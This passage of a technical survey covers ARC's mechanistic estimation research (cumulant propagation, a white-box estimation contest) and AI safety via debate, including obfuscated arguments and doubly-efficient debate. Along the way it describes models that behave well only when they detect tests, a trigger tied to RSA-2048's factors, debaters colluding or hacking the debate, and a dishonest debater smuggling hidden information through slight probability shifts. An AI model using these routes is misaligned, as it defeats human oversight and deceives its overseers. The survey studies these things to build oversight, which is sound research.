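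The claim in this version is only that a good explanation exists, and the "train and explain" version adds that an algorithm can find it. For every training algorithm T, which turns random bits s into weights, there is an explaining algorithm E that receives the same bits, takes at most a constant factor longer than T, and outputs π. The error bound then holds on average over s as well as c. If E took exactly as long as T, running both would take twice as long as training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

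G does not have to check that π is true, so the proposal has no counterpart to soundness. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that in the "train and explain" version, the error bound already covers whatever E produces. If G had to check π, it would need to be allowed to run longer by a factor of the size of θ, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical for a large network.

### What "mechanistic" is meant to exclude

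Ordinary sampling already meets the limits on time and error, so the principle rules it out only by requiring the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term with no formal definition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but G then runs the network on a hundred of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must give 100/2^n, about 0.0001 for n = 20, because the runs provide information about only those hundred inputs and the estimate for the others stays at 0. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, but G may give an estimate of 1 only if π provides that explanation.

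The rule against generalising from samples is needed because a deceptive model might behave well on a hundred test inputs after detecting that they are tests, though the rule would look perverse for an ordinary function. Mike Winer of ARC extends it to the parts of a model. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, the estimator must not treat them as correlated in general. It may choose at random which parts to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions about the rest.

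It is not obvious that an estimator with this handicap can match sampling. ARC's intuition comes from cases like this one. A simple argument implies that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the cause is that several gates share inputs, π can include that fact. If the cause is that only ten of the bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, π can identify those bits and G can try every combination. With time for only 512 of them, G would count the rest as evenly split and do slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC claims in general only that G matches sampling, although it expects G to do far better on highly structured networks.

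ARC also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N runs, and the sum of 1/N over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the sum of its squared errors finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems where this is possible, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But ARC announced on 4 December 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The matching sampling principle requires no speed-up, so it is still open.

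### Cumulant propagation

ARC has made the most progress on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies an activation function to each result. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The task is to estimate the network's average output when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

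Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are means, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, carries these numbers through the network without running it on any input:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
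2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums that enter the next layer's activation functions.
3. Replace each activation function with a polynomial that approximates it well around the estimated mean and variance, and use this to estimate the cumulants after activation, up to some order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then report the estimated mean of the output.

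For example, if a unit in the first layer computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, the sum has mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average of ReLU over such a Gaussian is 5/√(2π), or about 2.

A ReLU output is never negative and so can't be Gaussian, so the sums in later layers are only approximately Gaussian. In a wide random network they are close, because each sum combines many small and nearly unrelated terms. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of order 1/n^K, where n is the network's width. Cumulants that involve the same unit more than once don't shrink as the network widens, so the method handles them separately. Without this and a related adjustment, the error stopped falling with width.

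For any fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of n. At width 256, it could match the accuracy of 65,536 samples in about the time needed for 256, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and holds on average over random weights. It also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

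Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes using less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. With two layers the advantage was about a thousandfold, but with eight the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the center made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

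The advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. In another test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a final value exceeded 3. The method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. That many samples would have only about a 1% chance of including such an event.

An earlier experiment on trained models went less well. Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models, with one to four layers, would output a given rare token (a word or piece of a word) on random inputs. The post *low probability estimation in language models* describes two kinds of method. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the event more common, then corrects the estimate for this. Activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's approach, fits a distribution to the model's activations and extends it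 to cases too rare to appear in the sample. Importance sampling did better, which Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) counts as a negative result for ARC's methods.

Wu and colleagues also trained a network by lowering a mechanistic estimate of its error, as ARC's scheme requires. The network, of width 8, learned to imitate a random network of width 16, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse once the network being trained is no longer random.

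### A contest on deeper networks

In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms for estimating the average outputs of random networks. Entrants receive a network's weights and must make their estimates within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly predicts in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms will be mechanistic.

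The networks in Phase 1 were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and variations on sampling tended to win, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an entrant's survey written with help from a language model, describes successful entries that ran the networks on carefully spaced sets of inputs. One team also built an improved cumulant method, but its error was nearly eight times that of structured sampling on the same networks. The team's best entry combined the two approaches, using a calculated estimate for an early layer to correct the sampled result, which reduced the error by about 18%.

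For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, at 1,024 units by 16 layers, to help cumulant methods compete. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)^K for a network with L layers of width n. L/n fell from 1/8 to 1/64 between the phases, which for K = 3 would make this bound 512 times smaller. Entrants' reported results fit this pattern. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a one-person team ranked about tenth, reports that cumulant propagation scored about 200 times better than sampling on the new networks, where the score is the error multiplied by the share of the budget used.

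ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted budget, so 504aldo compressed it, with Claude writing all the code. Much of the accuracy came from replacing a computationally demanding set of fourth-order cumulants with the covariances multiplied by one number per layer. 504aldo fitted these numbers on eight public networks and does not know why the shortcut works. The shortcut relies on new networks resembling those eight, so it is unclear whether the compressed algorithm still counts as mechanistic.

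Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. ARC and AIcrowd do not appear to have published final rankings by early December. Nobody has yet shown how to match sampling as depth grows without limit, even for random networks.

### What the plan still needs

Winer lists five ingredients that ARC needs in order to align a powerful AI system in this way:

1. mechanistic estimators for a wide range of computations;
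2. tools that notice structure as training adds it to the weights and turn it into advice for the estimators;
3. a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages that people send to a chatbot, which developers know only through examples;
4. something to align to, meaning a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world;
5. optionally, mechanistic anomaly detection.

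The result for random networks provides part of the first ingredient. ARC compares it to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only low-order ones will miss them. One idea is to describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, but ARC says this doesn't quite work as stated. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

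Matolcsi doubts that a search could build adequate explanations during training. Language models spend most of their training learning to predict the next word. The search would have to find an explanation of why a model does this well that is general enough to explain any particular behaviour later, which Matolcsi calls "very daunting". A catastrophe detector C might help guide the search, because the search could work backwards from the fact that C rarely outputs 1, but Matolcsi knew of no method for doing this.

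In its 2026 reply, ARC said it no longer needs to choose what to explain. It hopes for a single explanation that helps the estimator answer typical questions about the model, although very specific questions may need extra advice.

Estimating the probability of catastrophe on real inputs raises a separate problem, which Matolcsi illustrates with a variant of the three-condition example. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would coincide about eight times in a trillion prompts. But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones, and no analysis of the model's weights will establish how often they do. ARC's usual answer, as Matolcsi reports it, is that an estimate only has to be as good as what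 the model knows. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it makes the estimates much less useful for predicting everyday misbehaviour, since a model usually doesn't know how often it will encounter inputs that trigger it. After more than a year at ARC, he still could not explain what the phrase "what the model knows" meant. If it means the probability that a scheming model assigns to seeing its own signal to attack, extracting that probability is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

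Winer's answer is to learn about the inputs from samples and use mechanistic methods only on the model. Training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world in that way. For example, suppose the inputs follow a bell curve of known width but unknown centre. Developers can estimate the centre from samples and calculate the model's average output over the whole curve, which is more accurate than averaging its outputs on those samples. This doesn't resolve Matolcsi's example, because 10,000 prompts that contain each of the three properties only twice provide almost no evidence of how often they all occur together. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

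The estimates could still be useful for training even if they are wrong about the real world, since training only has to lower them on every distribution the attacker can find. Matolcsi thinks this is promising, at least with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. But he doubts that an attacker could describe a realistic distribution on which failure is likely without knowing a single input that causes it. He also cites an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Any distribution developers can construct gives those factors an astronomically small probability, so the estimated risk would be too small to distinguish from estimation error. ARC accepts that D would have to include distributions that nobody can efficiently sample from, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

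The scheme also needs a C that M cannot fool. ARC plans to add an anomaly detector A, which outputs 1 when C reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason, and to train M to lower the expected value of the larger of C(M(x)) and A(x). This would make anomaly detection necessary unless developers can build a reliable C another way, such as by giving a weaker but trusted model a long time to examine each output.

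Even a perfect catastrophe detector would only identify outputs to avoid. To define which outputs are good, Winer suggests a function that defers partly to the user's future self and partly to the model's guess about an idealised version of that self. The function would have to reward a model for making the world better by the user's eventual judgment, but not for influencing that judgment. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects ARC to be unable to test any technique for it for years.

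## Debate as an interactive proof with a human judge

Debate uses only the statements that two AI systems make in front of a human judge, whereas ARC's proposals require analysing a model's weights. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to reward good answers to questions too hard for the person to judge directly.

### The rules

The simplest version runs as follows:

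1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same, so nobody has to defend a falsehood.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.

The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can take the answers from step 2 and skip the debate.

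The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater trained to win does best by being truthful, and nobody has to define honesty. Irving and colleagues hold that experiments have to test the claim in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. Each statement answers the one before instead of listing everything there is to say about the two places, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. The debate therefore follows one path through the tree of all possible arguments, and that path is good evidence about the rest of the tree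 only if both debaters choose their best replies. Similarly, a novice who can only count the score in Go can learn something about two professionals by watching them play each other.

### Why two debaters reach PSPACE

To see what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. Alone, the program can solve only problems that a computer can solve quickly. If one AI system can give it an argument, it can solve any problem in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, a completed grid certifies that a giant Sudoku has a solution.

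PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the question of who wins from a given position in Go, if the game has a turn limit. PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

A standard theorem translates every problem in PSPACE into a question about whether some formula with alternating "there is" and "for every" is true. Here is a short one, in which x, y and z can each be 0 or 1:

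there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z with (x = 1 or y = 1) and z ≠ y.

Alice says the formula is true and Bob says it is false. Alice chooses the "there is" values and Bob chooses the "for every" values, in the order they appear. Alice picks x = 1, Bob picks any y, and Alice picks the opposite value for z. The judge puts the three values into the formula, sees that both conditions hold, and declares Alice the winner. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, the formula would be false, and Bob would win by setting y equal to z. Whoever is right can always win, and the judge checks only one combination of values, even for a formula with 100 variables, which has about 10^30 combinations.

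Perfect play in debates of polynomial length settles every problem in PSPACE and no others. It can't settle problems outside PSPACE because a computer can work out who would win by searching the possible debates one branch at a time, which takes little more memory than storing one debate. This result is known as DEBATE = PSPACE.

For a more concrete case, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says that four are below 8, which is true, and three are from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob picks the second range, and she has to split that count too. After two more splits, she has to claim that a particular number that isn't prime, such as 15, is prime, and the judge only has to check that number. The same debate about the primes below 2^100 takes about 100 rounds.

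Complexity theorists studied such games long before anyone proposed them for AI. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine a voter who has time to hear only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They prove that if the candidates use the right format, the voter can settle any problem in PSPACE with high probability by hearing a constant number of randomly chosen bits.

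### The 2018 experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Two debaters saw the whole picture, and one had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them.

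The table shows how often the judge was right. In the last column, the liar had to name its digit before the first pixel and stick to it. In the column before it, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helped so much because the honest debater has to rule out many more lies when the liar can change its story. Successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was an artefact of the rules. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

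The experiment showed that honesty can have an advantage, but in a setting that favoured it. Every piece of evidence was true, and the debaters' moves were chosen by a search procedure, rather than by trained models, that could try thousands of continuations on the judge itself. The experiment did not test whether a person can follow an argument.

### Why one prover is not enough

An interactive proof with a single prover can also decide any problem in PSPACE, which raises the question of why debate needs a second AI system. According to the course notes *Lecture Notes 22*, Adi Shamir finished proving this result, IP = PSPACE, on 26 December 1989.

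The proof depends on rewriting logic as arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions give the right answers when x and y are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also evaluate them at other numbers. At x = 3 and y = 5, for example, "x or y" comes to −7. Such values have no logical meaning, but checking them makes lies easy to catch, because two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than ten points. If a prover describes the wrong polynomial and the verifier tests it at a point chosen at random from a million, the verifier misses the lie with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

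Now suppose that part of the formula is "the judge approves of text z", where z is a string of 0s and 1s. The verifier would need to know what the judge thinks of a text whose first character is 3 and whose second is 5, but no such text exists. *Algebrization* (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008) traces the problem to the last step of this kind of protocol, the only one in which the verifier evaluates the polynomial itself. The proof would work again if the oracle, here the judge, could also answer questions about such points, but a human judge can't.

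The failure extends beyond Shamir's method. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that for almost every oracle, a single prover is not enough to verify every problem in PSPACE. Their example also applies to human judgment. Suppose a person would approve some of about a million short texts and reject the others, and the question is whether the number approved is odd. A verifier with time to ask about a thousand texts will almost certainly miss any particular one, yet changing the person's opinion of that text would change the correct answer. A prover could send the same messages in both cases, and the verifier would nearly always reach the same verdict, which would be wrong in one of them.

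Two competing provers solve this problem the same way they count primes. Alice states how many texts the person would approve in each half of the collection, and Bob points to the half where she is wrong. They repeat this on that half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single text, which the person reads to decide who is right.

A result relativises if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. DEBATE = PSPACE relativises because the players still only choose values and the judge can query the oracle while checking the final formula. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, had already stated this for debates that the verifier reads in full.

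In 2025, Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) turned the point into a heuristic. They argued that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because people can answer questions but nobody can write a person out as a circuit. They call it a heuristic partly because they have not defined a "non-relativising result" precisely. They would welcome an application that broke the rule, since non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule applies only where the verifier is something like a person, so self-proving models, whose verifier is an ordinary program, can use the algebraic methods. A result that relativises may still be useless in practice, because an oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the machines. The rule does not exclude every protocol with one prover, since many useful problems are far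 easier than the hardest ones in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that a judge needs to read only about log n bits for any problem that debate can settle, where n is the length of the input. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of the judge's own calculation. The other, Bob, points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks it. If the calculation is a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find out which gate Bob is pointing to and three more to check that gate.

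But Russell and Sundaram had shown that a saving this large is not always possible relative to a random oracle. For any fixed k, some problems then require the verifier to read more than about n^k bits of the debate. The disputed step may be a person's opinion of a long passage, which someone has to read. The figure of 23 bits is therefore realistic for disputes about a known circuit, but not for disputes about whether a ten-page contract is fair.

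### Cross-examination

In 2019, Beth Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI tested debates between people on tricky physics questions. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, but dishonest debaters kept avoiding defeat by using ambiguous wording. A debater could use the same trick to claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, by saying that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. Whichever count the opponent challenges, the debater includes 5 in that range, listing 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second.

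To fix this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since. Here the honest debater asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second claim is false. If it says yes, the honest debater asks the same about "between 0 and 5" and can show either that the ranges overlap or that the first claim is false. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge. People can only imitate this procedure because they can't be copied exactly, as AI systems can.

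In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long. Suppose Alice claims that a list of 10^30 yes-or-no choices satisfies a set of rules, each involving three entries. The list is too long to write down. In an ordinary debate, Alice could invent three suitable entries for whichever rule Bob challenged. With cross-examination, Bob asks separate copies of Alice for one entry each, so they have to answer from a list fixed in advance. If no valid list exists, that list must break some rule, and the judge has to check only that rule.

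Here too, an older result uses algebra to prove that two cooperating provers who cannot communicate with each other also reach NEXP, but Chang and colleagues showed that this fails relative to almost every oracle.

| Class | Enough if the verifier can rewrite the problem as polynomials | Enough with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers who can question separate copies of each other |

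Cross-examination may make debaters hard to train. It rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. The OpenAI team suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only its own.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof that DEBATE = PSPACE does not need the kind of hardness assumption used in the password proof, but it requires strong assumptions about the judge and the debaters.

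The judge must be right about the small questions that debates end with. The theorem holds for every oracle, including a judge with mistaken opinions, in which case perfect play produces whatever answer follows from the mistakes. In the debate about a million texts, a judge with an error rate of one in 10,000 would misjudge about 100 texts. A dishonest debater who can predict one of these errors can build a false total around it and win. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, which helps if their errors are independent. But AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges, and lists preventing debaters from exploiting them as an open problem.

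The theorem also assumes perfect play, which training might not find. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, so the first debater to lie again wins. They consider it plausible that nearly perfect play would be nearly honest, but concede that this is "far from a solid argument".

The game also has to stay zero-sum. If both debaters were rewarded when they seemed honest, they could collude on a consistent set of lies, and a debater capable of hacking the system that runs the debate could arrange for both sides to win.

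Finally, the debaters have unlimited computing power. To expose a false count of the primes below 2^100, Bob has to know in every round which half of Alice's claim is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. A real debater may be sure that an argument is wrong but unable to find the flaw, and a dishonest opponent can deliberately choose such arguments.

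## Debaters with limited computing power

When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can win by making a long, flawed argument for a false conclusion if neither debater can locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Their simplest example uses the unfactored 617-digit number RSA-2048. Fast tests show that it isn't prime but don't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number.

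Suppose Alice splits the range into 1,000 intervals and claims that none contains a prime factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so at most two of her 1,000 claims are false. Even if the judge could check any interval Bob chose, a random challenge would expose her at most 0.2% of the time. Bob would need to challenge at least 684 intervals to have a 90% chance of catching her. With a million intervals, a single random challenge would have at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of exposing her.

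The judge can't fix this by rejecting every argument that Bob says has a hidden flaw. Suppose Alice argues for a true conclusion in 1,000 correct steps. A dishonest Bob can claim, as the honest Bob did, that some step is wrong but he doesn't know which. If the judge checks one step, it will be correct, as it almost always would be in the false argument. The judge therefore usually can't tell the two arguments apart and has to accept both or reject both.

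Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA-2048 argument itself to work on a judge. Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof that the primality test works, so his failure to find a flaw in Alice's argument means little. They worry more about false arguments that look like honest ones, and give a recipe in formal logic for building arguments with a hidden flaw.

To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a claim A that seems as likely to be true as false. She then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because the implication is false if A is true and counts as true if A is false. Alice defends each assertion the same way, using a new claim with even odds. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false. Each is equally likely to be the false one, and Alice doesn't need to know which it is.

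### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in the OpenAI debates between people. The debates were about physics questions, involving things like icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The team wanted careful judges who didn't know much physics, so it accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

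Cross-examination and other rules had dealt with ambiguous and evasive answers, but debaters could still build obfuscated arguments. As far as the team could tell, this was possible for every physics question it was studying. A debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the sub-claim, then repeats this many times. By the end, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer.

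The team saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step. Honest arguments could be just as long and fragile. The team partly wrote out two of them, and each had about 30 subquestions with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

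These examples show that people can construct such arguments, but the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic's value was also less clear in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier tricks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still treats the experience as a sign that debaters are likely to end up using obfuscation in some settings.

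An honest expert could tell the judge that the opponent's argument looks contrived. But this impression may come from having solved many similar problems, and such experience is hard to turn into an argument for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many more answers than they could explain to a layperson step by step.

They conclude that we can trust a long argument only if random checks would find a flaw. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. In complexity terms, this reduces the class of problems debate can handle from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, where a prover can write a polynomial-length certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time using random choices.

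### Challenging one step of a transcript

Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to save the judge's time. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have limited computing power, though the dishonest debater may have unlimited power.

Both debaters receive the same instructions, M, which may call for human judgment. For example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to collect the published studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of human judgment. Alice claims that following the instructions leads to "yes", and Bob disputes this. The debate then runs as follows:

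1. Alice writes a transcript of every step, predicting what people would say wherever the instructions call for judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step. If it involves human judgment, the judge puts that one question to a person.
4. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

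Suppose first that every question has a fixed human answer. Then the honest side always wins. If the instructions lead to "yes", Alice can write a correct transcript, and Bob has no error to point to. If they lead to "no", a transcript that ends in "yes" must contain an error. Bob follows the instructions himself and points to the first entry where his transcript differs from Alice's.

Obfuscation fails because Bob can check every step himself. To prove by trial division that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice would have to write out more than 10^300 divisions, and she couldn't replace them with a few large claims that nobody can check.

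In the table, T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the amount of memory it uses, and l is the length of a question to a person. K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's judgments. The bounds leave out constant factors.

| Human judgments | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions put to people | How often the honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
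| Fixed, without cross-examination | T log T | S log T | A constant number | Always |
| Fixed, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | A constant number | Always |
| Random, with cross-examination | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² | At least 60% of the time |

The protocol above is the one in the second row. Without cross-examination, Alice states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through the computation. Bob chooses the half that contains an error, and they repeat this with that half until one step remains. Bob can always choose correctly because he can run both halves. The judge has to read each memory state in full, so the judge's time depends on S.

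Alice may also propose her own solution, such as a plan for the caffeine review with a written justification. M is then a procedure for checking the solution. The time bound assumes that an honest Alice already has a solution, so it excludes the work of finding one.

### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also treat an answer as random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person. Alice now claims that M outputs "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3. If she is wrong, the probability is below 1/3. The debate proceeds one step at a time:

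1. Alice states a probability p̂ that the next entry in the transcript is 1.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. The entry is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
3. Bob can stop the debate and dispute p̂. The judge then collects many independent answers to the question. Alice loses if the share of 1s is too far from p̂, and wins otherwise.
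4. If Bob never objects, the last entry decides the debate.

As long as one debater picks a number uniformly at random, the result in step 2 is uniformly random, so a dishonest opponent can't steer it. To keep the numbers independent, each debater gets the other's number from a separate copy of the other debater. In the caffeine review, Alice might say that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, Alice wins when the share of raters who see one is close enough to three quarters.

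Since estimates of probabilities always contain small errors, the final answer must not depend on them too strongly. Let O be the oracle that represents human judgment and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x and every O′,

|Pr[M^O(x) = 1] − Pr[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × max_z |Pr[O(z) = 1] − Pr[O′(z) = 1]|,

where z ranges over the possible questions. In other words, a small change in the answers can change the result by at most about K times as much.

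Suppose 1,000 people each have a firm yes-or-no opinion. If M asks one person at random and reports the answer, K is about 1. Changing everyone's chance of saying "yes" by 0.1 percentage points changes the chance that M reports "yes" by at most 0.1 points. If M asks everyone and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, K is about 1,000. If each person then has an independent 0.1% chance of giving the opposite answer, the result changes about 43% of the time.

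The number of questions people must answer grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only when K is well below √T. In the odd-or-even example, K² is a million, although there are only 1,000 people to ask.

### What the constants require

The published constants show how far this is from practical use. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, d is 150K, rounded up to a whole number. To settle one disputed step, the judge collects r answers, where

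r = 192 d² ln 100.

With K = 1, d is 150 and the number of answers the judge needs, r, is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. Alice loses if the average of those answers differs from her stated probability by at least 1/(4d), which is 1/600 or about 0.17 percentage points. With K = 10, the judge needs about two billion answers.

The honest debater needs even more answers but can simulate them. At each step, it estimates a probability from 192 d² ln(100T) simulated answers. For K = 1 and a computation of 1,000 steps, that is about 50 million answers per step, or 50 billion in total. The guarantee of winning 60% of the time is also weak, and raising it to 99% by majority vote takes about 130 debates.

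These numbers could be lower. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative to the probability bound in the proof, would give the same guarantee for the judge with a sixth of the answers, about 3.3 million. The narrow tolerance accounts for most of the answers needed, because halving the permitted error requires four times as many.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It confirms that the protocol gives the right result, and it counts the questions each party asks, but it doesn't cover memory or other computing time. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend trusting the Lean version if in doubt.

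The tolerance also gives a dishonest debater some freedom. With K = 1, an honest Bob objects only if his estimate differs from Alice's by at least 1/300. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that Alice can shift many of her probabilities slightly and still win. She can use the pattern of shifts to give the judge information about an unrelated matter, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The paper suggests checking for persistent shifts across several steps, which leaves Alice less freedom but gives the verifier more work.

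### Which problems the protocol covers

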